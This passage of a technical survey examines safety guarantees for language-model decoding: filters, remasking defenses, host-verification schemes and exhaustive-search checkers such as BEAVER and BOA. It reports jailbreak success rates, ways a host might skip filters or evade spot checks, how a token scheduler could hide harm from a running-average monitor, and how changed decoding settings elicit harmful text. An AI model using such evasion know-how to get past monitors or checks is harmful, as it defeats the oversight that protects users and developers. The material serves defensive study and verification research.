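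The main theorem is that if some way of choosing tokens has a finite average penalty, then the best way stays within the budget with probability 1. If it had any positive probability of exceeding the budget, its average penalty would be infinite. The theorem therefore assumes that a safe way of choosing tokens exists and that the sampler has found the best one. In practice, Ji and colleagues use a large finite penalty and a limited search over possible continuations. With this method, 91.04 percent of responses stayed within the budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100 percent did for Beaver-7B, which had safety training. Alpaca's failures show that the search did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The paper leaves deliberate attacks to future work.

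Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, do consider attacks. Their sampler generates several drafts in parallel, keeps a running average of each draft's risk, and refuses when every average is too high. Under an assumption about the risk scores, they prove a smaller upper bound on the attack success rate than for a monitor that judges one token at a time. But a smaller upper bound does not prove that fewer attacks succeed. The running average also gives older risk scores less weight as the draft grows, so a scheduler that picks tokens could presumably hide a short harmful passage among harmless words.

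### Steering and remasking

Diffusion models allow a different kind of intervention, because the sampler can remask text. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) combines steering with remasking. At every pass, the method estimates from the model's internal states how risky the partial text is, and pushes the states at the blanks toward refusal, more strongly when the risk is higher. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier checks the block. If it looks unsafe, the sampler blanks the whole block and 80 percent of the prompt, then fills them in again.

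Blanking the prompt breaks up the attacker's wording. A template attack succeeded against LLaDA 82.0 percent of the time without blanking and 63.4 percent of the time with the full defense. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three attacks.

| Benchmark | LLaDA | With the defense | Dream | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 41.4 | 22.7 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
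| HarmBench | 50.4 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| StrongReject | 47.5 | 25.6 | 21.0 | 18.5 |

The defense roughly halves the rates for LLaDA but barely helps Dream, for which adding a safety reminder to the prompt worked better. Lee and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their classifier checks the text only once, so it cannot catch harm that first appears in a later block. Checking after every block lowered the success rate of the template attack on LLaDA from 59.3 to 52.6 percent, according to one judge, but raised the extra computation from about 20 to 39 percent.

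### Who has to use the filter

An exact filter can withstand nearly everything users can do in the earlier table, including choosing freely among the tokens it permits. But someone who downloads the model can run the same weights without the filter. A2D at least changes the weights, so they would have to work around it.

The guarantee therefore holds against a host's customers as long as the host applies the filter to every response. It also holds against the host, but only if someone can check that the filter is applied.

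### Checking what a host ran

One way to check for a different model or sampler is to run the model again and compare the results. The check has to distinguish such a change from harmless variation, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, all with greedy decoding, gave 80 different responses.

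Their method uses a shared random seed. Many samplers draw a token by adding random noise $g_i$, computed from the seed, to each token's score $\ell_i$ and taking the highest result:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T\,g_i)$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A verifier with the same weights, settings and seed can recompute this choice for every token of a response. If the host's token differs, the verifier measures how far it fell short of the winner. An honest host matches the verifier on more than 98 percent of tokens, and the mismatches are mostly near ties.

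With false alarms limited to 1 percent, Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens when its weights had been compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save money. Smaller changes took more text, up to a few thousand tokens for a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For one of the three models, the standard test missed this temperature change when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, but caught it when the hardware matched. The method should also expose a host that suppresses the stop token, because the verifier's own calculation would select that token where the host continued.

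The verifier needs the weights, so an outsider can check a host of an open-weight model but not a company that keeps its weights secret. A test that needs thousands of tokens checks a batch rather than each response, so a host that skips its filter once in ten thousand responses could pass. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested constrained decoding. A verifier could presumably replay the filter along with the draw, but the host would have to disclose it.

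Some other methods check the model's computation rather than how its tokens were sampled. The host sends compressed records of the model's internal states, and the verifier recomputes them. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest host could write any text, then run the correct model over it and submit records that pass the check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, therefore adds two checks. The text must end with a stop token or at the maximum length, and its tokens must have plausible probabilities under the declared model. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a public verification system meant to catch hosts that skip layers, compress weights or cut responses short.

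Cryptographic proofs would be stronger, but Karvonen and colleagues cite systems that need many minutes of computing for a single token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by splitting the model's computation into chunks and proving only a random selection. If $b$ of $M$ chunks are wrong and the verifier picks $s$ of them, it misses every wrong one with probability

$$\binom{M-b}{s}\Big/\binom{M}{s}$$

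For a model with 70 billion parameters, there are $M = 161$ chunks, and faking one intermediate result makes two of them wrong. A random check of 16 chunks would miss both 81 percent of the time. If the host cheated this way in 20 responses, it would have a 1.5 percent chance of escaping every check. Random checks therefore deter habitual cheating much better than they deter cheating on a single harmful response.

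Verification can also limit what a compromised server does. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server and smuggles out the model's weights by encoding them in its choice of tokens. For a 30-billion-parameter model, checking against the seed reduced the attacker's capacity to smuggle data to less than 0.5 percent of the original. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is unclear because the abstract gives a limit of 1 percent but the list of contributions gives 0.01 percent.

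In all these schemes, the host has a reason to cooperate, because it may lose business or access if it fails a check requested by a customer, a regulator or the model's developer. The owner of a downloaded copy writes the prompt, runs the sampler and reads the result, and never has to show anyone a seed or a proof. Even a valid proof would only show which sampler the owner ran on the responses they chose to submit. They could run the same weights again without the filter and submit nothing from that run.

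## Checking a decoder by exhaustive search

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without a filter, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know what the model does without one. One way to find out is to search the model's possible responses with a program, and several research groups have built such programs. They can establish bounds for short answers, but each search assumes one fixed way of sampling.

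### Model checking and the size of the search

A model checker is a program that takes a requirement and an exact description of a system, explores every state the system can reach, and reports whether the requirement holds. The program with two processes and a shared counter has only about a dozen reachable states, so a model checker finds the wrong total immediately, while a thousand ordinary tests may miss it.

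Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm also calculate how likely an event is. Users write requirements in a formal language, often probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In PCTL, the "bounded harm" requirement is $P_{\le p}[F\ \text{harmful}]$, where $F$ means "at some point". Kwiatkowska and Parker consider exhaustive search a main advantage over simulation, which only estimates such probabilities from samples.

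Language models have far too many states to search completely. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sampler choosing among ten tokens at each step can produce $10^{20}$ different 20-token responses. Checking a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. Any practical program must leave most responses unexamined, and its guarantee depends on how it accounts for them.

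### LLMCHECKER and the likely texts

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMCHECKER, which calculates the probability that a model writes a text with some measurable feature within a few tokens. The user supplies a prompt, a maximum length and a function that assigns each text a whole number, such as a sentiment score or a count of gendered words.

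The program then builds a Markov chain whose states are texts. From each text, it follows the most probable next tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or it has taken $k$ of them. For each text it extends, it sends the remaining probability to a separate end state. When the chain reaches the maximum length, the program passes it to Storm along with the query.

In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $k=15$. The text leaned toward male words with probability 0.0365 and toward female words with probability 0.0030. The chain for male words had 255,085 states and took about 13 hours to build and check. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B continued almost exactly as the novel does with probability 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

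These numbers are exact for the reduced chain but not for the language model. Five steps keep at least $0.8^5=0.33$ of the probability if every step reaches the threshold of 0.8, but they may keep less if the limit of 15 tokens takes effect before a step reaches it. The 0.0365 is a lower bound because the texts behind the end states could also lean toward male words. An upper bound would have to add all the probability in the end states, which could be 0.67 or more.

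For the same reason, a result of zero is weak evidence. Gemma-7B and an older model, BERT, scored zero for gendered words, but Gross and colleagues report that neither produced useful text from that opening. The limit on tokens, $k$, can also leave out part of the probability. When Gross and colleagues raised $k$ from 9 to 32,000 in a two-token test of Gemma-2B, the chain grew from 499 states to 9,637 and the probability of male words rose from 0.004 to 0.005.

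*Refusal Is Not Robustness* applies the same reduction to harmful requests. None of its four models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, but in the reduced tree the probability of one was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models. These are lower bounds too, since the discarded probability goes to an "unknown" state.

The order changed when each request was wrapped in 18 known attack templates and scored by its highest probability across them. The Qwen models then reached 0.91 and Mistral 0.78. A ranking of models on one set of prompts may therefore not hold on another, even when the calculation covers many responses.

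### BEAVER and two-sided bounds

BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, bounds the probability that a response passes a judge from both sides. It keeps a tree of partial texts. Each leaf of the tree is a response the judge has accepted, a response the judge has rejected, or a text that is still unresolved. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability that the model produces the text $s$, then

$$\sum_{s\ \text{accepted}}\mu(s)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{acceptable response})\;\le\;1-\sum_{s\ \text{rejected}}\mu(s)$$

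At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved text with the highest probability. If the text is complete, the judge classifies it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once and adds every possible next token to the tree. It stops when no unresolved text has a probability above the tolerance $\epsilon$.

In the example with shell commands, the first run of the model gives `ls` probability 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and `rm` 0.12. BEAVER follows the most likely texts. It accepts `ls -la` (0.30), `ls` alone (0.18) and `echo ~` (0.10), then rejects `rm -rf /home` (0.09). The bounds are now 0.58 and 0.91. The remaining 0.33 belongs to unresolved texts that each have a probability below the tolerance of 0.08.

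The bounds are valid because extending a text only divides its probability among the extensions, so the leaves' probabilities always add up to 1. Every acceptable response is either an accepted leaf, an unresolved leaf or a continuation of an unresolved leaf, so its probability counts toward the upper bound. The lower bound includes only responses that the judge has accepted. Both bounds hold after every step, so a user can stop at any time. BEAVER may also discard unlikely tokens to save memory, provided it adds their probability to the upper bound, which makes the interval wider but keeps it correct.

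Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that taking the most probable text first is optimal. Any program of this kind has to run the model on every unfinished text with probability above $\epsilon$, and BEAVER runs it on exactly those. There are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ such texts of each length, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. For a 32-token response and a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs.

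However, BEAVER can reach the tolerance with bounds that are too wide to be useful. If a model always chose between two equally likely tokens, every ten-token text would have a probability below 0.001. If no response ended before then, BEAVER would stop with bounds of 0 and 1. It works best when the model concentrates its probability on a few texts.

The table shows results for toxic language on 300 prompts, each combining a request with an adversarial system prompt. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the model responds acceptably less than 90 percent of the time, and as safe if it proves that the model does so at least 90 percent of the time. The last column gives the average bounds on the probability of a toxic response.

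| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 0.76 to 0.98 |

Verifying one prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Given the same budget, BEAVER proved that 7.6 times as many prompts risked producing toxic text, but only 1.2 times as many risked producing insecure code. For leaked email addresses, the two programs classified prompts similarly, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs of the model.

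The factor of 7.6 is impressive but easy to misread, because the sampling program also had to prove its verdicts with certainty. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of those were toxic, an ordinary statistical test would leave almost no doubt that the true rate exceeds 10 percent.

The toxicity judge probably also helped BEAVER, because BEAVER can discard a whole branch of the tree when its beginning is toxic, which it can't do with the judge for email addresses.

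Proving safety is harder than proving risk. To show that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, the combined probability of the rejected and unresolved texts must be at most one in a million. For Qwen3-4B, the total probability of the unresolved texts alone averaged 0.22, with responses of at most 32 tokens.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that establishes only lower bounds on harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The method builds part of the tree, guided by signs of harmfulness inside the model, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful texts it finds. Errors in the guidance don't invalidate the bound, because the sum includes only texts actually found to be harmful.

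BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues extend them by drawing prompts at random and generalizing statistically from that sample. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts in their email test are risky.

They also tested two models that reason before they answer, sampling the reasoning and then bounding the risk of the answer. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was provably risky in 22 percent of cases for one model and 49 percent for the other.

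### BOA and the effect of decoding settings

BOA, the program by Lin and colleagues, looks for a single harmful response that is not too unlikely. It takes a model, a prompt $x$, a decoding strategy $D$ (such as top-p with a given temperature), a judge and a threshold $\tau$. The problem is to decide whether

$$\exists r:\quad \Pr\nolimits_D(r\mid x)\ge\tau(|r|)\quad\text{and the judge classifies } r \text{ as harmful}$$

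where $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Because long texts always have small probabilities, the threshold depends on length. It equals $\epsilon$ times the average probability of a response's first $|r|$ tokens, which they estimate from harmless prompts. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, a harmful response qualifies if it is at most 10,000 times less likely than a typical response of the same length.

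Lin and colleagues describe this as harm that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but the definition doesn't imply that. If a typical 20-token response has a probability of one in a million, the threshold is one in ten billion. Together, the harmful responses above that threshold could be common or extremely rare. BOA can therefore show that the model can produce harmful text, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would see it.

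BOA ran for ten minutes on each of 128 harmful prompts. With each model's default settings and $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the share of prompts for which it found a harmful response ranged from 7.0 percent for Llama 2 to 95.3 percent for Vicuna. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the share was 24.2 percent, about twice the 11.7 percent that plain sampling found with the same number of tokens. Changing that model's settings had an even larger effect.

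| Settings for Llama 3.1 8B | $\epsilon$ | Prompts with a harmful response found |
|---|---|---|
| Default (top-p 0.9, temperature 0.6) | $1$ | 12.5% |
| Default | $10^{-4}$ | 24.2% |
| Default | $10^{-8}$ | 31.3% |
| Top-k, with $k$ = 5, 10 or 20 | $10^{-4}$ | over 90% |

Top-k always leaves alternatives to a refusal. If a model gives the word "Sorry" a probability of 0.999, top-p with $p=0.9$ keeps only that word, but top-k with $k=5$ also keeps four others, however unlikely they are. But part of the difference may come from the threshold, which is defined using the average probability under the same decoding strategy. Settings that produce more varied text make each response less likely, which lowers the threshold and lets more harmful texts qualify.

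For 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA found nothing at Llama's default settings but found a harmful response at other settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training has fitted the model too closely to the default settings. The 30 prompts are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because 69.5 percent of the searches at default settings ran out of time.

BOA found harmful responses for 31 prompts, timed out on 89 and completed the search for only 8. It therefore timed out on at least 22 of the 30 prompts that appeared safe, so these may well have harmful responses above the threshold at the default settings too. The result still shows that harmful text is much easier to find under other settings.

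BOA also tested a model with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its internal states. It found no harmful responses at the default settings, and with top-k and $k=5$ it found them for three of 128 prompts (2.3 percent). The small increase is encouraging because top-k was by far the most revealing setting for Llama, but a search that finds no harmful response may have run out of time before reaching one.

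Evaluating an attack only under greedy decoding can also miss many prompts that can elicit harmful responses. One attack generated prompts to make Qwen 3 misbehave, and 13.3 percent of them worked under greedy decoding. BOA found harmful responses for 46.9 percent of the same prompts.

If BOA finds a harmful response, the decoder can produce harmful text, as long as the judge is right. Lin and colleagues chose their default judge because it led to the most discoveries in a trial, 70.0 percent compared with 52.6 percent for a larger model of the same family. This criterion is risky because a judge that mistakes harmless text for harmful would also lead to more discoveries.

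If BOA completes a search and finds no harmful response, then none has a probability above the threshold, though many less likely ones could exist. Between 41 and 70 percent of searches timed out, depending on the model, and a timeout doesn't show whether a harmful response exists above the threshold. The paper therefore describes BOA as a tool for disproving safety.

### The worst case over schedulers

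All three programs hold the schedule fixed. LLMCHECKER and BEAVER use the model's own probabilities at temperature 1. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover other decoding settings, though their method would work with any setting that stays the same throughout a response. BOA accepts many settings but keeps one for the whole search. None of the three checks a scheduler that changes the settings during a response based on the text so far.

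Standard methods for Markov decision processes fill this gap, at least in principle. Let $W(s)$ be the highest probability of harm that any allowed scheduler can achieve from the partial text $s$. For a finished text, $W(s)$ is 1 if the judge classifies it as harmful and 0 if not. For any other text,

$$W(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions the scheduler may take at $s$. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe the general method for a limited number of steps, which is to work backward from the end and choose the best action in each state. Applying it to decoding is an inference.

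For the toy model, suppose the scheduler may use honest sampling or greedy choice at each step. The calculation starts with the second step.

| Text so far | Honest sampling | Greedy choice | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Compliance | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0298 | 0.01 | 0.0298 |

The worst case is the 0.0298 already found for a scheduler that reads the opening before choosing its second rule. Greedy choice throughout gives 0 and honest sampling throughout gives 0.0278, so checking only these two fixed rules would underestimate the worst case. Switching at a fixed point from honest sampling to greedy choice gives 0.02, and the reverse order gives 0.01, so checking those schedules wouldn't reveal it either.

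The table of $W$ values also serves as a certificate, because anyone who has the model can check each row separately against the formula without repeating the search. The table identifies the worst scheduler, which takes the maximizing action in each row. Choosing between actions at random would not raise the value, because an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one.

PRISM and Storm handle Markov decision processes, so extending LLMCHECKER in this way should be fairly simple. Each text would get one action for each permitted setting, and the query would become $P_{\max=?}[F\ \text{harmful}]$. For a given set of texts, the extension needs no extra runs of the network, because temperature and truncation only transform scores that the program has already computed.

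The unexplored texts are harder to handle because the scheduler can now move probability into them. Setting $W$ to 1 for each of them still gives a valid upper bound, and setting it to 0 gives a valid lower bound.

Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and 10,000 others have a probability of one in a million each. At temperature 1, a search can ignore the 10,000 tokens and miss only 1 percent of the probability. At temperature 2, each token's weight is the square root of its probability, so the 10,000 tokens have a total weight of 10, while the most likely token has a weight of 0.995. The 10,000 tokens then hold 91 percent of the probability, and ignoring them makes the upper bound nearly useless.

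A host could avoid this by limiting the temperature or by enforcing truncation, which removes the unlikely tokens from both the model's output and the search. These limits don't bind someone running a downloaded copy, so a useful bound for that case would require the search to cover the unlikely tokens too.

### Counting partial texts in any order

If each of an answer's $L$ positions can be blank or hold one of $c$ plausible tokens, a masked diffusion model can reach $(c+1)^L$ partial texts. A left-to-right model reaches only the $1+c+c^2+\dots+c^L$ texts that are filled from the start without gaps. The table compares the two counts for 20 positions.

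| Plausible tokens per position | Partial texts, left to right | Partial texts, any order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | about 1 million |
| 2 | about 2.1 million | about 3.5 billion |
| 10 | about $1.1\times10^{20}$ | about $6.7\times10^{20}$ |

When many tokens are plausible at each position, exhaustive search is infeasible for both left-to-right and masked diffusion models, and the free filling order adds little to the difficulty. The free order matters most when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each position, which is when a left-to-right search works well. With one plausible token per position and 512 positions, a left-to-right model has 513 partial texts, while a masked diffusion model has about $10^{154}$.

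The order in which the sampler filled the positions does not affect what comes next, because the network's only input is the current partial text. The recursion can therefore treat all the filling orders that lead to the same partial text as a single state, which keeps the count from being even larger. Twenty positions have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ filling orders, but only about a million different sets of filled positions.

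Each state also has many actions. When all 20 positions are blank, a scheduler that fills one blank at a time has 20 possible first moves, and one that can fill any number at once has more than a million.

With remasking, a run may return to an earlier partial text, so the search can no longer work backward from the end. Kwiatkowska and Parker list methods that still work when runs can contain loops, such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates the values of all the states, bringing them closer to the right answer each time. Capping the number of remaskings makes the backward calculation possible again, but each state must then include how many remaskings are left.

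Restricting the order shrinks the search far more. If the sampler must finish each block of 16 positions before starting the next, as in the small model that Turok and colleagues tested, a 512-position answer with one plausible token per position has about 2.1 million partial texts instead of $10^{154}$. Running a network on each would take a lot of compute but would be possible, though the result would hold only where somebody enforces the restriction.

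### Why steps rarely commute

Model checkers for concurrent programs have a standard technique, called partial-order reduction, for examining fewer orders of steps. If two processes write to different variables, their steps commute, meaning that either order leads to the same result, so the checker follows only one. This can greatly shrink the search.

Two steps that fill blanks are independent only if swapping them changes neither which positions are filled nor the probabilities. Filling position 3 and then position 8 leaves the same positions filled as the reverse order, but the probabilities match only if a token in position 3 does not change the network's predictions for position 8, and vice versa. A network that uses the whole partial text for every prediction will almost never meet this condition exactly, because even distant words usually change the prediction by a tiny amount.

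If the decoder fills one blank per pass and samples each token from the model's unaltered probabilities, a weaker condition would also let a checker skip one order. Every pair of tokens would have to pass Kim's swap test in every partial text. Trained networks do not pass it exactly, so the result of skipping an order would be approximate.

The approximation is also least reliable where safety depends on it. Two details in the middle of a recipe may barely affect each other, but an opening refusal and dangerous instructions later in the answer may affect each other strongly. A checker could safely skip an order only if it had a proven limit on the error.

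### Comparing one schedule with another

The recursion deals with "bounded harm", which depends only on the highest probability. Some requirements instead compare probabilities under different schedulers or from different starting points. In *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020) extended PCTL to express such comparisons for Markov decision processes. They proved that checking them is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

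Schedulers that combine memory with random choices make exhaustive search difficult. To check a single upper bound over all schedulers, the search only needs to cover those that always take the same action in the same state. A finite system has finitely many of these, so the check always ends.

Comparisons can require more complicated schedulers. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a state where the scheduler can either leave or stay, and the goal is to leave with probability exactly 0.5. Always leaving gives probability 1, and always staying gives 0. A scheduler without memory that has a positive chance of leaving at each visit will eventually leave with probability 1. To get 0.5, a scheduler has to toss a fair coin once and remember the result.

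"Equal distributions" can still be checked. All schedulers give a finished text the same probability exactly when its highest and lowest probabilities are equal. The recursion computes the highest, and the same formula with a minimum computes the lowest. In the earlier two-token example with inconsistent predictions, the forbidden text had probability 0.01 in one order and 0.10 in the other, so the check would fail on that text. The obstacle is the number of finished texts, since each needs its own pair of calculations.

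The undecidability result could apply to more complex comparisons, such as whether every scheduler that refuses two groups of users equally often also harms them equally often. Answering this requires comparing several probabilities under the same scheduler, so the highest and lowest values of each are not enough.

Even then, a maximum length and a cap on remasking would make the question decidable. There would be only finitely many possible histories, so a finite list of probabilities would describe a scheduler completely. The requirement would become a statement about polynomials in those probabilities, and Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide all such statements about real numbers. This decidability result follows from the definitions and is not a published result about decoding. The calculation would be far too large for anything beyond a toy model.

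Ábrahám and colleagues make the problem decidable in another way, by allowing only schedulers without memory or random choices. Checking whether at least one such scheduler satisfies a requirement is then NP-complete, and checking whether all of them do is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves either problem in time polynomial in the number of states, and here the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text. The restriction also excludes a user who counts failed attempts and changes the settings after the tenth, unless the state includes that count.
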